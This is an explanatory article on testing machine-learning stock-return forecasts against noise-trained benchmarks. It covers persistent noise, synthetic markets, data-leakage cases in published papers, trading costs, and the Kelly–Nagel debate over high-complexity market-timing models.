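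Independent noise is too weak a benchmark for the features in the lower rows of the table. A column of independent random numbers has an autocorrelation of zero, so q is zero and its t-statistics behave normally. A researcher who used such columns as the benchmark would set the threshold at about 2. When R² is 10%, a useless feature with an autocorrelation of 0.98 would pass that threshold nearly 30% of the time, assuming its t-statistics still roughly follow a bell curve.

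Searching through features makes the problem worse, because it tends to pick the persistent ones. In simulations with 824 months, Ferson and colleagues let the analyst choose the best of several unrelated features. With ten to choose from, the threshold was 2.9 when expected returns were constant and 4.0 when they had an autocorrelation of 0.95 and an R² of 10%. With 100, the thresholds were 3.6 and 5.3.

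The formula also shows that persistence does no harm if expected returns have no autocorrelation, because q is then zero however slowly the feature moves. Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin (1999), in *Spurious Regressions in Financial Economics?*, an earlier draft of the 2002 study, checked this with persistent features and found thresholds between 1.87 and 2.13. A high t-statistic from a persistent feature is therefore still valid evidence that expected returns change over time, as long as the researcher did not search for the feature, but it is weak evidence that this particular feature predicts them.

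The same problem arises with long-horizon forecasts, even when monthly returns are unpredictable. If a researcher forecasts the return over the next 12 months and repeats this every month, neighbouring targets share 11 of their 12 months, and this overlap alone makes the target persistent.

One remedy is to change the feature. Ferson and colleagues subtracted the feature's average over the previous 12 months from each value, and with 2,000 months of data the threshold fell from 6.08 to 2.33. Granger and Newbold recommend using changes in place of levels for highly autocorrelated variables. Both changes throw away any real information in the feature's level. A researcher who wants to keep the level has to make the noise persistent instead.

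### Building slow noise

Noise with a chosen autocorrelation ρ takes one extra line of code. For each stock, the researcher draws a first value from a bell curve and then computes

zₜ = ρ × zₜ₋₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × eₜ

where eₜ is a new draw from the same bell curve each month. The square root keeps the spread of the values constant over time. Ranking the stocks on z every month and spacing the ranks evenly between 0 and 1 gives a noise feature with the same histogram as independent uniform noise. The only difference is that a stock ranked near the top this month will probably be near the top next month. To make noise features overlap as real ones do, the researcher can draw the e values of different features from a joint distribution with the right correlations.

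A noise feature's persistence has a large effect if the pipeline deducts trading costs. If the strategy buys the top tenth of stocks and shorts the bottom tenth, and the noise is drawn independently each month, a stock in the top tenth has a 10% chance of still being there a month later. The strategy therefore replaces about 90% of its holdings every month. With an autocorrelation of 0.98, it replaces about 14%. If each purchase or sale costs 0.1% of its value, the annual cost is about 4.3% with independent noise and 0.7% with persistent noise. For a strategy whose returns have a standard deviation of 10% a year, these costs lower the Sharpe ratio by 0.43 and 0.07 respectively. A strategy built on a useless but persistent real feature would beat most of those built on independent noise, only because it trades less.

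Generated noise lacks the irregularities of real features, such as sudden jumps, missing values and similarities between companies in the same industry. Shifting the real features in time preserves them. In a circular shift, the researcher moves every feature forward by the same number of months and puts the months that fall off the end at the beginning. Guo and colleagues used the same idea in their noise runs, which moved whole blocks of features to other dates.

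A shift breaks the link with returns only if it is long enough. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) compared eight designs on a related problem, using data on 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters. It measured how well a simple statistical test could identify which of 71 types of corporate action directly affect which items in a company's accounts, taking experts' judgements as the correct answers. The test had a 0.658 probability of ranking a true link above a false one, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

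When Jonnalagedda and colleagues shuffled the experts' labels, the average score was 0.501. When they kept the labels and shifted each company's actions in time, the average was as high as 0.556, because companies that take a given action differ from those that don't, whatever the date. This reduced the test's lead over the noise from 0.157 to 0.102. Shifts of one quarter scored between 0.627 and 0.675, about the same as the real data, because the test covers the four quarters after each action and a short shift leaves the real effect inside that window. They therefore used shifts of at least five quarters for their main benchmark.

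A persistent feature needs a much longer minimum shift. If a feature follows the formula above with a monthly autocorrelation of 0.95, its values have a correlation of 0.54 when they are 12 months apart and 0.05 when they are 60 months apart. With a minimum of 60 months in either direction, the 240 months of the running example allow 121 circular shifts, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/122, or 0.008. With an autocorrelation of 0.98, even the longest possible shift, 120 months, leaves a correlation of 0.09.

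Circular shifts also pair some returns with features from later years. A company's size in 2015 partly reflects its return in 2005, so such pairs give the model real information about returns it should be unable to predict. For features built from prices, shifts that pair returns only with older features are safer, though the researcher then loses the first years of data.

### Synthetic markets

The remaining option is to replace the returns with those of a simulated market in which nothing is predictable. A pipeline that regularly finds profits there has a fault. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) uses this idea in an audit with five synthetic markets.

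| Market | How it generates daily returns | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | Independent draws from a bell curve | Picking the best of many attempts |
| Volatility regimes | Calm and turbulent spells lasting about 50 days on average, with three times the volatility in turbulent ones | Scaling data with information about future volatility |
| Bid–ask bounce | A rise tends to be followed by a partial fall, and the reverse | Errors in timing, or trading at prices no investor could get |
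| One factor | Exposure to a common factor that averages zero, plus noise | Mistaking exposure to risk for skill |
| Volatility clustering | Large moves make further large moves more likely, in either direction | Misjudging significance when volatility varies |

Four of the markets are unpredictable from past returns, but the bid–ask market is predictable. Dealers buy at a slightly lower price than they sell at, so recorded prices jump back and forth between the two even when the asset's value stays the same. In the simulation, each day's return has a correlation of −0.4 with the previous day's. An investor could not profit from this, because they would have to buy at the dealer's higher price and sell at the lower one.

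The audit runs the whole pipeline many times in each of five markets. In each run, the pipeline selects its best strategy on early data, and the audit records that strategy's absolute t-statistic on later data. A pipeline fails if its result in any market exceeds the 1 − α/5 quantile of the results in that market, where α is the acceptable chance of failing a sound pipeline. With α at 5%, that is the 99th percentile. Dividing α by five accounts for the pipeline's five chances to fail.

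The rule as Nikolopoulos states it has a gap, because it takes the threshold from the audited pipeline's own runs. A pipeline that used future returns would have very large t-statistics in every run and would raise its own threshold. The paper's appendix avoids this by setting the thresholds at the 95th percentile of results from a baseline that trades on random signals.

Nikolopoulos tried six pipelines in four of the markets, leaving out volatility clustering, with 1,000 simulations each. The measure was how often the later t-statistic exceeded 1.96, which should happen about 5% of the time:

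- A pipeline that used the next day's return exceeded it every time in every market.
- A pipeline that bet on reversals of the previous day's return exceeded it every time in the bid–ask market and 4% to 7% of the time elsewhere.
- A pipeline that chose the best of 100 noise predictors exceeded it 5% to 6% of the time, although its t-statistics on the early data were significant in at least 99% of simulations.
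- A pipeline designed to earn its returns from exposure to a common factor exceeded it 2% to 6% of the time.

The last result shows a weakness in the one-factor market. Its factor earns nothing on average, so a pipeline that relies on it also earns nothing and passes. In a real market, some kinds of risk earn a premium, so the same pipeline could show a profit that its owner could mistake for skill.

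Nikolopoulos also used a synthetic market to explain why a neural network trading SPY took positions on 69% of calm days and 89% of turbulent ones. On 30 simulated histories with volatility clustering but nothing to predict, the network took positions on 69% and 79%, so about half of the increase appears without any signal. On the real data after 2015, it earned 0.39% a year more than holding SPY after adjusting for risk, with a p-value of 0.93.

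Passing the audit is weak evidence for a strategy. Nikolopoulos calls it a "stress test, not a certification", since a pipeline can pass and still find nothing real or fail to cover its trading costs. The test on later data also misses rare signals. In another set of simulations, returns tended to keep going in the same direction after a large move. The test detected a strong signal in every simulation when a move of one standard deviation was enough to trigger it, but in 6.5% of simulations, barely more than chance, when it took three standard deviations. A move that large happens on about 3 of the 1,008 days in the test period.

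If the settings of the five markets are public, a researcher can also tune a pipeline until it passes the audit, for example by adding a rule that stops it trading when daily returns have a correlation near −0.4. Nikolopoulos proposes drawing the settings at random from a range. Researchers would get one set of draws for development, and the auditor would keep another set private for the final test. This works only if the auditor limits the number of attempts, because each pass or fail reveals something about the private settings.

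### Choosing a null for the claim

The right noise benchmark depends on the claim being tested. Noise runs should keep everything that would still be true if the claim were false, and remove only the relationship that the claim asserts.

To test whether a set of features predicts returns, the researcher should keep the real returns, the slow movement of the features and the overlap between them. Noise with matched autocorrelation does this, as do long time shifts. Independent uniform noise is good enough when the features change quickly and the pipeline involves little searching.

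A test of whether one new feature improves an existing model should replace only that feature with noise, because replacing all the features tests only the model as a whole. The noise should be as persistent as the new feature and, like a knockoff, should have the same correlations with the other features.

To test a pipeline for leakage, use of synthetic returns is better than replacing the features with noise, as long as the pipeline rebuilds its price-based features from those returns. Replacing the features is the wrong test because it also removes any leaked information, so a leaking pipeline would easily beat its noise runs. Synthetic returns can't reveal a leak in other data, such as company accounts dated too early.

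When more than one null fits the claim, Jonnalagedda and colleagues recommend reporting the result against the strictest valid one. The choice can decide the outcome. In the running example, the best of 20 settings had a p-value of 0.07 against independent noise. Suppose that the features and the expected returns both have an autocorrelation of 0.95 and that expected returns account for 1% of the variation. Under the formula for persistent features, applied to the strategy's monthly returns, the Sharpe ratios of useless strategies vary about 9% more than under independent noise, which raises the p-value to about 0.13.

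## If a model beats its noise-trained copies, what has been shown?

The strategy in the running example failed its noise benchmarks. If its Sharpe ratio had been 0.80 instead of 0.60, the same calculations would have given p-values of about 0.003 against independent noise and 0.01 against slow noise, and the pipeline would have passed.

Beating the noise-trained copies is evidence that the features, as the pipeline processes them, carry information about the measured outcome that neither chance nor the pipeline's own search explains. It doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, or that an investor could have earned money from them.

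The measured outcome can be wrong. *This Australian has shaken the world of bond quants to its core* (Australian Financial Review, 2023) describes an influential paper on corporate bonds whose data recorded some February returns as January's and appeared to omit some bonds' most extreme losses. After other researchers corrected the dates, the paper's factors, portfolios meant to capture particular sources of return, behaved much like a simple bond benchmark. The paper's authors retracted it. A model that forecast the uncorrected returns could have beaten all of its noise-trained copies even though those returns were wrong.

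### The penalty for useless features

Noise-trained models can be easy to beat because many forecast worse than a forecast that ignores the features. For example, when a linear regression on k useless features is fitted to T months of returns, the true coefficients are all zero, but the regression estimates each with some error.

1. Suppose that returns have a variance of σ², and that the features are uncorrelated and scaled to a variance of 1. Each estimated coefficient then has a variance of about σ²/T.
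2. To forecast a new month, the regression multiplies each coefficient by that month's feature value and adds up the k products. This gives the forecast a variance of about σ² × k/T.
3. The new return is unpredictable and contributes its own variance, so the expected squared error is about σ² × (1 + k/T).
4. The historical mean has an expected squared error of about σ², so the out-of-sample R² of the regression is about −k/T.

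With 20 features and 240 months, the loss is approximately 20/240, or 8.3%, which is slightly too low. If the features are normally distributed, the exact loss for k features and T months is k/(T − k − 2), which here is 20/218, or 9.2%, whether or not the features are correlated.

The same penalty applies to real features. To match the historical mean, the 20 features would have to explain k/(T − 2) of the monthly variation in returns, or 8.4%. The smoothed earnings ratio that Campbell and Thompson tested had an R² of 0.43%. Even a regression on one feature that truly explained 0.43% of the variation would need nearly 20 years of training data to match the historical mean.

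A model can therefore beat noise and still lose to the historical mean. Suppose the 20 features together explained 5% of the variation in returns, which is far more than forecasters usually find. The model's out-of-sample R² would average −3.7%, against −9.2% for its noise-trained copies. Its errors would still be larger than those from forecasting the average past return every month.

The penalty is much smaller for models that shrink their coefficients. A ridge regression retuned on noise usually forecasts a value close to the historical mean, so the noise-trained copies are nearly as hard to beat as the mean.

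### Forecasts that use no features

The historical mean is one of several simple benchmarks, and the hardest one to beat depends on the asset. For individual stocks, it is usually a forecast of zero. For the whole market, zero is easier to beat than the historical mean because the average excess return is positive. The squared error of a zero forecast exceeds that of the true mean by a fraction equal to the squared monthly Sharpe ratio, which is about 1.2% for the US market. A model that had learned only the average return would therefore have an R² of about 1.2% when compared with a zero forecast.

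A market-timing model can also beat random strategies and still do worse than holding the market. Over 20 years, a strategy that goes long or short at random has an expected Sharpe ratio of zero, and only 5% of such strategies exceed 0.37. A model with a ratio of 0.45 would pass that test, but holding the market has earned a ratio of about 0.5.

Zachary David, who has built trading models and reviewed academic ones, makes the same point about short samples in *Accountability, Generalizability, and Rigor in Finance Research*. David examines a neural network that forecast five-minute movements of 100 large US stocks over five months of 2013. The S&P 500 returned 16% in that time and closed higher on 60% of days. David recommends comparing such a network with a forecast that always bets in the same direction, and with one that bets the last movement will continue.

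The Office of Financial Research reports in *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) that new deep learning methods did best on data with rich, repeating patterns, such as certain measures of stress in funding markets. They helped less with asset returns, where a simple benchmark was hard to beat. All the methods forecast each series from its own past alone, so the results don't rule out gains from using company characteristics or news.

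### The Clark–West adjustment

The economists Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a way to remove the k/T penalty from the comparison with a simpler forecast. For each month of the test period, the researcher computes

fₜ = (rₜ − r̄ₜ)² − [(rₜ − r̂ₜ)² − (r̂ₜ − r̄ₜ)²]

where rₜ is the return, r̄ₜ the historical mean and r̂ₜ the model's forecast. The formula starts with the squared error of the historical mean and subtracts that of the model. It then adds back the squared gap between the two forecasts, which is the amount that useless features add to the model's error on average. If the average of f is significantly above zero, the features have some connection with returns. The usual threshold is a t-statistic of 1.645, for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

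Multiplying out the squares leaves

fₜ = 2 × (rₜ − r̄ₜ) × (r̂ₜ − r̄ₜ)

so the test checks whether returns tend to be above average when the model forecasts that they will be. It doesn't penalise forecasts for being too extreme, and a model with a negative R² can pass. In the example above, where 20 features explain 5% of the variation, the out-of-sample R² averages −3.7%, but f averages 10% of the variance of returns.

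Researchers disagree about whether to use the Clark–West adjustment. Its supporters want to know whether returns are predictable at all, and regard the penalty as a distraction caused by limited data. Its critics reply that an investor who had used the forecasts would have suffered those errors. Both sides are right about their own questions. A significant Clark–West statistic alongside a negative R² is evidence of a signal, but it doesn't show that anyone should have used the forecast. A noise benchmark scored by R² has the same limitation, because the noise-trained copies are penalized too.

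Such a signal may still be useful if the researcher shrinks the model's forecast toward the historical mean. In the example, weighting the forecast 36% and the historical mean 64% would raise the out-of-sample R² from −3.7% to about +1.8%. The researcher has to choose the weight before seeing the test period, since choosing it afterwards is another search. The Clark–West adjustment doesn't correct for any search, so a researcher who tried 20 models and tested only the best would still find too many significant results.

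### Leakage in the pipeline

A noise benchmark exposes data leakage only when it occurs outside the features. If the code that selects models, sets portfolio weights or calculates profits uses future returns, it will do so whatever the features contain, and the noise-trained copies will score far better than useless features should.

A study of mutual funds shows how small such a fault can be. Its original version, published in 2023, reported that machine learning could choose funds with an annual alpha of 2.4% after costs. Jürg Fausch and five colleagues then found that the code updated the portfolio's weights with the next month's returns instead of the current month's. Santos, DeMiguel and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and Fund Characteristics Help to Select Mutual Funds*, acknowledge the error in a notice on their replication files.

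The portfolio changed its funds once a year. Between changes, a fund's weight should grow after the fund does well. The error seems to have made the weight grow with the return the fund was about to earn, which would help any portfolio, even one of randomly chosen funds. The monthly gain is roughly the variance of monthly returns across the funds. If those returns had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the gain would be 0.09% a month, or about 1.1% a year.

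According to Swedroe's *Machine Learning Can't Pick Winning Funds*, correcting the code lowered the best algorithms' annual alpha by 1.37 to 1.42 percentage points. The investment adviser IFA gives the corrected t-statistics as 1.14 and 1.29. A noise-trained copy would have revealed the error, because a model that picks funds at random shouldn't gain anything before costs. The code for portfolios labelled EW and AW, which appear to use no model, had the same error.

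Santos and colleagues report that a long-short version of the portfolio still has a significant alpha. They also say they can restore the original result by training on quarterly data, changing the tuning method and rebalancing every quarter. They did this after the corrected result had failed, so a noise benchmark for the new version would have to include those changes in the search.

A researcher who looks only at the p-value can easily miss a pipeline leak. The leak raises the scores of both the real model and the noise-trained copies, so a model with a small real advantage could still rank near the top. The researcher also needs to check the noise scores. In the running example, they average a Sharpe ratio of about 0.42. If they averaged 1.5, something in the pipeline would be wrong.

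### Leakage in the features

When future information is in the features, replacing them with noise removes it, so the real model passes for the wrong reason.

This may have happened in a widely discussed paper on stock indices. In *A deep learning framework for financial time series using stacked autoencoders*, Bao, Yue and Rao (2017) used a neural network to forecast the next day's closing price of six indices. They reported that trading on the forecasts between October 2010 and September 2016 earned an average of 46.0% a year on the S&P 500, compared with 7.0% for buying and holding.

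Before training, they smoothed the prices with a wavelet transform, which splits a series into slow and fast movements. The simple version they used, the Haar wavelet, works on pairs of neighbouring values. Suppose an index closes at 100 on Monday and 102 on Tuesday:

1. The transform stores the pair as its average, 101, and half the difference, 1.
2. The smoothing step treats small differences as noise and shrinks them, here to zero.
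3. Rebuilding the prices from what is left gives 101 for both days.

Monday's smoothed price is higher than its actual price only because the index rose on Tuesday. A model given both prices can learn to buy whenever the smoothed price is higher. Smoothing the averages again, as Bao and colleagues did, spreads information across four days or more.

David argues that the paper smoothed the whole price history at once, which would have put later prices into every earlier feature. The paper doesn't specify whether the smoothing used only past prices. In a HackerNoon post, a blogger rebuilt the model to test the idea. A basic network without smoothing got the direction right just over 50% of the time. Smoothing the whole series raised accuracy to the mid or high 60s, while smoothing step by step with past data lowered it below 50%.

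In *Quality Research vs. Poor Research*, Kinlay used a simpler model at the forecasting stage, also failed to reproduce the profits, and suspects the same cause. Neither had the original code, so their results make the leak likely but don't prove it. Kinlay also appears to misread the paper as claiming 90% to 95% forecast accuracy. Those figures seem to be correlations between forecast and actual price levels, which are high for almost any forecast close to the latest price.

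The accuracy figures are unimpressive. The forecasts for the S&P 500 missed the actual price by 1.1% on average. If daily returns have a standard deviation of about 1%, a forecast that tomorrow's price will equal today's would miss by only about 0.8% on average. Bao and colleagues compared their model with three other neural networks and a buy-and-hold strategy, but not with that forecast.

Separately, the paper's profit formula adds trading costs instead of subtracting them. The strategy paid 0.01% per trade and, under the formula, bought and sold every day. Over 250 trading days, the costs come to 5% of the amount in each trade, so if the code followed the printed formula, the reported annual return would be 10 percentage points too high.

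David reports that by January 2018 PLOS ONE, the journal that published the paper, was investigating both it and an earlier paper on Asian index futures whose prediction method Bao and colleagues had followed. One of the two groups of authors (David doesn't say which) admitted at least one mistake in the text but denied any in the code.

A researcher can catch this kind of leak by cutting the data off at a given date, recalculating the features and comparing them with the originals. If adding Tuesday's prices changes Monday's features, those features use future information. The synthetic markets in Nikolopoulos's audit can also reveal the leak.

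Neither check detects hindsight in the choice of features. A backtest that starts in the 1980s may use a company's asset growth to forecast returns, even though the best-known study of that relationship appeared in 2008. Lehigh University's *Are Machine Learning Investment Returns Overstated?* describes an attempt to avoid such hindsight by giving models more than 18,000 signals built from financial statements, whether or not anyone had published them. The models still made money, but far less than in earlier studies. A language model that has memorized past prices from its training text has a similar advantage in a backtest.

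A result can be suspicious for its size alone. Rice University describes research on options trading in which look-ahead errors produced average gains of more than 3% a day. At 3% a day, $1 would grow to about $1,700 in a year of trading.

### Equal odds and free trades

In *Fitting to Noise or Nothing At All*, David criticised a paper by Matthew Dixon, Diego Klabjan and Jin Hoon Bang that used neural networks to forecast 43 commodity and currency futures. For each five-minute period, the networks predicted whether the price would fall, rise or stay the same. Their paper reported an average accuracy of 42% and a Sharpe ratio of 3.29.

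It compared this accuracy with 33%, the expected score if all three outcomes were equally likely. But prices of rarely traded contracts often don't move for long periods. If a contract's price is unchanged in 60% of periods, always forecasting "no change" is right 60% of the time, and a model with 42% accuracy is much worse. Comparing the model with a noise-trained copy would have avoided the mistake, because a network with useless features learns to predict the most common outcome.

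David found that four of the five contracts listed with the highest accuracy did not trade. For the fifth, copper, the table gave the best of ten results, while the median of the ten was about 33%.

Comparing the model with noise-trained copies would not have revealed the other main problem, which is that the backtest assumed every order went through immediately at the mid-price, halfway between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest any seller accepts. Suppose those prices are 100.00 and 100.10, so the mid-price is 100.05. If the model correctly forecasts that the mid-price will rise to 100.09, the backtest records a gain of 0.04. A real trader would buy at 100.10 and, if the gap between the two prices stayed the same, sell at 100.04, losing 0.06.

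Random forecasts make nothing on average when trades execute at the mid-price, so a model that predicts small price movements would pass the noise benchmark while losing money in practice. David notes that the most profitable contracts were roughly the least traded, where the bid-ask spread is usually widest, and argues that none of the strategies would have made money if trading had not been free.

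Dixon and colleagues acknowledged in the paper that their assumptions were "of course inadequate to demonstrate alpha generation capabilities", and described the backtest as a starting point. The journal, *Algorithmic Finance*, later appointed David as an area editor to help develop guidelines for machine learning papers. In his 2019 editorial for the journal, *Information leakage in financial machine learning research*, David wrote that researchers were still making the same routine mistakes as ten years earlier, and that more complex models made them easier to hide.

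### Known risks

A model may find real information that investors already know about. Stocks with low prices relative to their accounting value and stocks that have recently risen have both earned higher average returns in the past, and investors can buy low-cost funds that follow these patterns. A model that picks up these patterns will beat noise, because noise-trained portfolios don't consistently favour either group.

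To check for this, researchers regress a strategy's returns on those of known factors. Suppose the passing strategy, with its Sharpe ratio of 0.80, earned 8% a year with a standard deviation of 10%. Suppose also that its returns moved by half as much as those of a factor that earned 6% a year with the same standard deviation. The factor accounts for 3 points of the return, leaving an alpha of 5% with a t-statistic of about 2.6. A search through 20 useless strategies would produce an alpha that significant about 10% of the time, so the strategy would pass a noise benchmark scored by the Sharpe ratio but fail one scored by alpha.

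*Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (Kirtac, 2026) reports on a strategy that uses a language model to trade on company news. The strategy earned 0.34% a day after costs, with an alpha of 0.182%, so a little under half of the return seems to have come from known factors. The model also predicted the direction of three-day returns with 78.7% accuracy, which is implausibly high for stocks and casts doubt on the other results.

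Kirtac also proposes placebo tests that shuffle the news signals across dates or companies, partly to rule out factor exposure. Shuffling across companies can't rule it out, because it removes any tilt towards recent winners along with the news. A strategy that only bought recent winners would therefore beat the shuffled versions.

### Trading costs and backtesting programs

If a real model and its noise-trained copies trade equally often, costs reduce all their returns by about the same amount and hardly change the ranking. A strategy can therefore rank first among 1,000 runs and still lose money after costs.

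*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline cost of 0.18% of the value of each trade for buying large US stocks through a retail broker. If the passing strategy replaced 90% of its holdings every month, it would pay 7.8% a year in trading costs, almost all of its 8% return.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether the choice of backtesting program affects the result. They ran 15 strategies through five programs, using 2020 to 2024 prices for 180 large US stocks. With no trading costs, all five programs gave identical returns. With costs, the largest difference in total return between two programs was below 0.5% for 12 of the strategies. It reached 3.71%, or less than 1% a year over the five years, for a strategy that replaced its whole portfolio every month and paid 0.36% per trade. The choice of program never changed a Sharpe ratio from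 positive to negative.

Software faults can matter more than these differences. Backtrader, a popular program, divides the commission rate by 100 by default, without warning the user. A researcher who entered 0.18% would charge the strategy 0.0018%, and the annual cost of 7.8% would appear as 0.08%. Another program, which Yin and colleagues excluded from the comparison, stopped after 62 of the 1,258 trading days without reporting an error. The same faults would affect noise-trained copies tested in the same program, so running the strategy through a second program is a better check for them.

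## Does a stock market forecast built from thousands of random transformations beat noise?

A model without leakage can still make money for reasons that have little to do with what its features contain. Since 2024, finance researchers have argued over whether this is true of a model that seemed to time the US stock market well with 12,000 features and only 12 months of training data. Both sides tested the model on artificial predictors but reached opposite conclusions because they built those predictors differently.

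### Features made from random waves

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou introduced the model in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2024. They forecast the monthly excess return of the whole US stock market, using data from 1926 to 2020. They started with 15 ordinary predictors: the market's return in the previous month and 14 economic and financial variables, such as inflation, interest rates and the ratio of dividends to share prices. They then expanded these into random Fourier features, which are waves running through random mixtures of the predictors:

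sin(2 × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₅x₁₅)) and cos(2 × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₅x₁₅))

The x's are the month's 15 predictors, put on a common scale, and the w's are weights drawn at random from a bell curve. Each set of 15 weights gives two features, so 6,000 sets give 12,000 features.

Suppose there were only two predictors, with values of 1.0 and −0.5 this month, and the computer drew weights of 0.3 and 0.8. The mixture is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and the sine of twice that is about −0.20. If the predictors returned to the same values 30 years later, the feature would again be −0.20, because the computer draws the weights once and uses them for every month. A noise feature gets a new random value each month, regardless of the economy. Random Fourier features therefore carry the information in the 15 predictors and nothing else. With enough of them, a linear regression can approximate almost any smooth relation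 between the predictors and returns, including curves and interactions that nobody specified in advance.

Drawing new random weights produces another version of the same model, so it doesn't provide a noise benchmark. Kelly and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 sets of weights, which reduces the effect of chance in the weights but doesn't test whether the predictors matter. A noise benchmark for this model has to replace the 15 predictors with noise or break their connection to returns.

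### The argument for larger models

Statisticians have traditionally advised forecasters to use as few parameters as they can, and a regression with 12,000 coefficients and 12 observations goes against that advice. Kelly's (2025) lecture slides, *The Virtue of Complexity*, explain why it might work anyway.

With fewer features than the 12 training months, an ordinary regression has one best set of coefficients. As the number of features approaches 12, the regression fits the 12 returns more closely, but the coefficients become huge and the forecasts extreme. Beyond 12, many sets of coefficients fit the training returns perfectly, and a method called ridgeless regression picks the set with the smallest coefficients. Each extra feature adds more such sets, so the smallest coefficients shrink further and the forecasts become less extreme. The forecast error therefore falls for a second time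 as the model grows, a pattern known as double descent.

Large models approximate the unknown relation better than small ones. Kelly and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, this benefit outweighs the added error from estimating more coefficients, so the Sharpe ratio of a market-timing strategy rises with the number of features, P. Kelly therefore advises researchers to "use the largest P you can compute". However, 양 (2025), in *Virtue of Complexity*, lecture slides from Seoul National University, points out that the Sharpe ratio rises with complexity if the model is missing part of the true relation, but falls if the model already includes every relevant signal. The theory also does not imply that adding unrelated features helps.

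To test the theory, Kelly and colleagues fitted models with between 1 and 12,000 features to rolling 12-month windows. Each month's forecast set the size of the next month's position in the market. The strategy's volatility spiked at around 12 features and then fell, as the theory predicts, while its average return rose with the number of features. The largest models had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4, and their alpha against the market had a t-statistic of 2.9. Holding the market would have given a higher Sharpe ratio of about 0.5, so the claim depends on the alpha. Kelly and colleagues report similar patterns for foreign shares, bonds, commodities and currencies.

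Twelve months is a very short training period. A predictor as good as Campbell and Thompson's best would need decades of data to reach a t-statistic of 2, and most of the 15 predictors barely change within a year.

### How the forecast becomes an average of recent returns

Nagel (2025) argues in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that the model learned nothing useful from those 12 months. The argument focuses on ridgeless regression with 12,000 features.

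1. Write the ridgeless coefficients as a formula and substitute them into the forecast. The forecast becomes w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂, a weighted sum of the 12 returns in the training window.
2. The weights depend only on the features. They measure how closely this month's features resemble those of each training month, and they adjust for how closely the training months resemble one another.
3. With thousands of random waves, the similarity of two months is approximately exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between their 15 original predictors. The 12,000 features therefore drop out of the calculation.
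4. Predictors such as the dividend ratio change slowly, so the most recent months are usually the most similar to the present. They get the largest weights.
5. When the predictors are volatile, all the distances grow and all the weights shrink, so the strategy takes a smaller position.

Suppose last month's predictors are at a distance of 0.5 from today's, and those from six months ago are at a distance of 1. Their similarities to today's predictors are 0.61 and 0.14. If the predictors had moved twice as fast, the distances would be 1 and 2, and the similarities would be 0.14 and 0.0003.

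The result is a momentum strategy, which buys after prices have risen, combined with a rule that cuts the position in volatile times. Kelly and colleagues noticed that their strategy tended to reduce its holdings before recessions and concluded that the model had learned to do so. Nagel argues instead that the weights shrink because the predictors become more volatile around then.

Any linear regression forecast is a weighted sum of past returns, so that form is not a flaw in itself. With many decades of training data, the same method would average the returns that followed periods when conditions resembled today's. With 12 months, it can use only returns from the recent past.

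Kelly and colleagues also rescaled the features within each window, so the similarity formula no longer holds exactly. Nagel found that a slightly adjusted version still gave forecasts with a correlation of 0.93 with those of the full model. Nagel then wrote down a far simpler rule:

forecast = 0.05 × (1/v) × (12r₁ + 11r₂ + … + 1r₁₂) / 78

Here r₁ is the latest monthly return, r₁₂ is the oldest, and v is the average variance of the 15 predictors over the past 12 months. The latest return gets 15% of the total weight and the oldest about 1%. This rule estimates no coefficients from returns, yet its alpha had a t-statistic of 3.68, compared with 2.42 for the large model. Nagel used returns that were not scaled by volatility. With the original scaling, the large model's t-statistic was 2.81, matching the published result. Once Nagel controlled for the simple rule as well as the market, the large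 model's alpha fell by about two-thirds and its t-statistic fell to 0.95. Almost all the gains of both strategies came before the 1970s.

Nagel tested whether the large model had learned that momentum works by altering the returns so that momentum no longer worked. He added a random shock to each month's return, and part of that shock reversed over the next two months. A model that learned from its training data should have switched to betting on reversals, or at least stopped betting on momentum. The large model kept the same kind of momentum weights and lost money, with an alpha t-statistic of −1.84. This is just short of significance at the usual 5% level, but a negative alpha is hard to reconcile with learning.

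### Kelly and Malamud's reply

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) respond to Nagel and to two other critiques. They argue that the criticisms have little bearing on the theory or the original findings.

Their best evidence against Nagel is a placebo test. They generated artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones and had the same correlations with one another, but no connection to returns. When they trained the model on these, its forecasting power disappeared. If persistent predictors were enough to produce a profitable momentum strategy, the placebo should have made money too.

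Kelly and Malamud also regard Nagel's simple rule as a distillation of the large model. Nagel found the rule by taking the large model apart, so the fact that the rule can imitate the model's forecasts doesn't show that they were worthless. Nobody was timing the market by the variance of these 15 predictors beforehand, and an investor in 1950 would have needed some reason to choose that rule over countless others. Kelly and Malamud also reply that Nagel altered the returns but left the predictors alone, so a model can't be expected to find a link between them that he never put there.

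This reply explains the model's lack of profit on the altered returns better than it explains the losses. Nagel also points out that last month's market return is one of the 15 predictors, so the model did have some information about reversals.

The other critiques concern the original study's setup. Daniel Buncic found that simple models did better than complex ones if the regression included an intercept, a constant that can absorb the average return, and if the random draws were combined differently. Kelly and Malamud answer that they left out the intercept on purpose, because a model with one relies on the well-known momentum effect. Buncic's way of combining the draws averages the forecasts of many small models, which in their view amounts to a large model. They add that small models may have higher Sharpe ratios but do much worse on the information ratio, which divides a strategy's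 alpha by the volatility of the returns that the market doesn't explain.

Álvaro Cartea and two colleagues showed that errors in measuring the predictors can make larger models worse. Kelly and Malamud consider this a special case of their theory and observe that enough added noise will ruin any model. They argue that results from data with artificial noise don't overturn results from real data.

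### Two placebos, two answers

In the August 2025 revision of his paper, Nagel challenges the placebo test. Kelly and Malamud had drawn the monthly shocks to their artificial predictors from a normal distribution with constant variance. Real predictors have calm years and turbulent years, and the large model takes bigger positions in the calm ones. The artificial predictors kept the slow movement of the real ones but not their changes in volatility, so a strategy built on them couldn't time the market by volatility.

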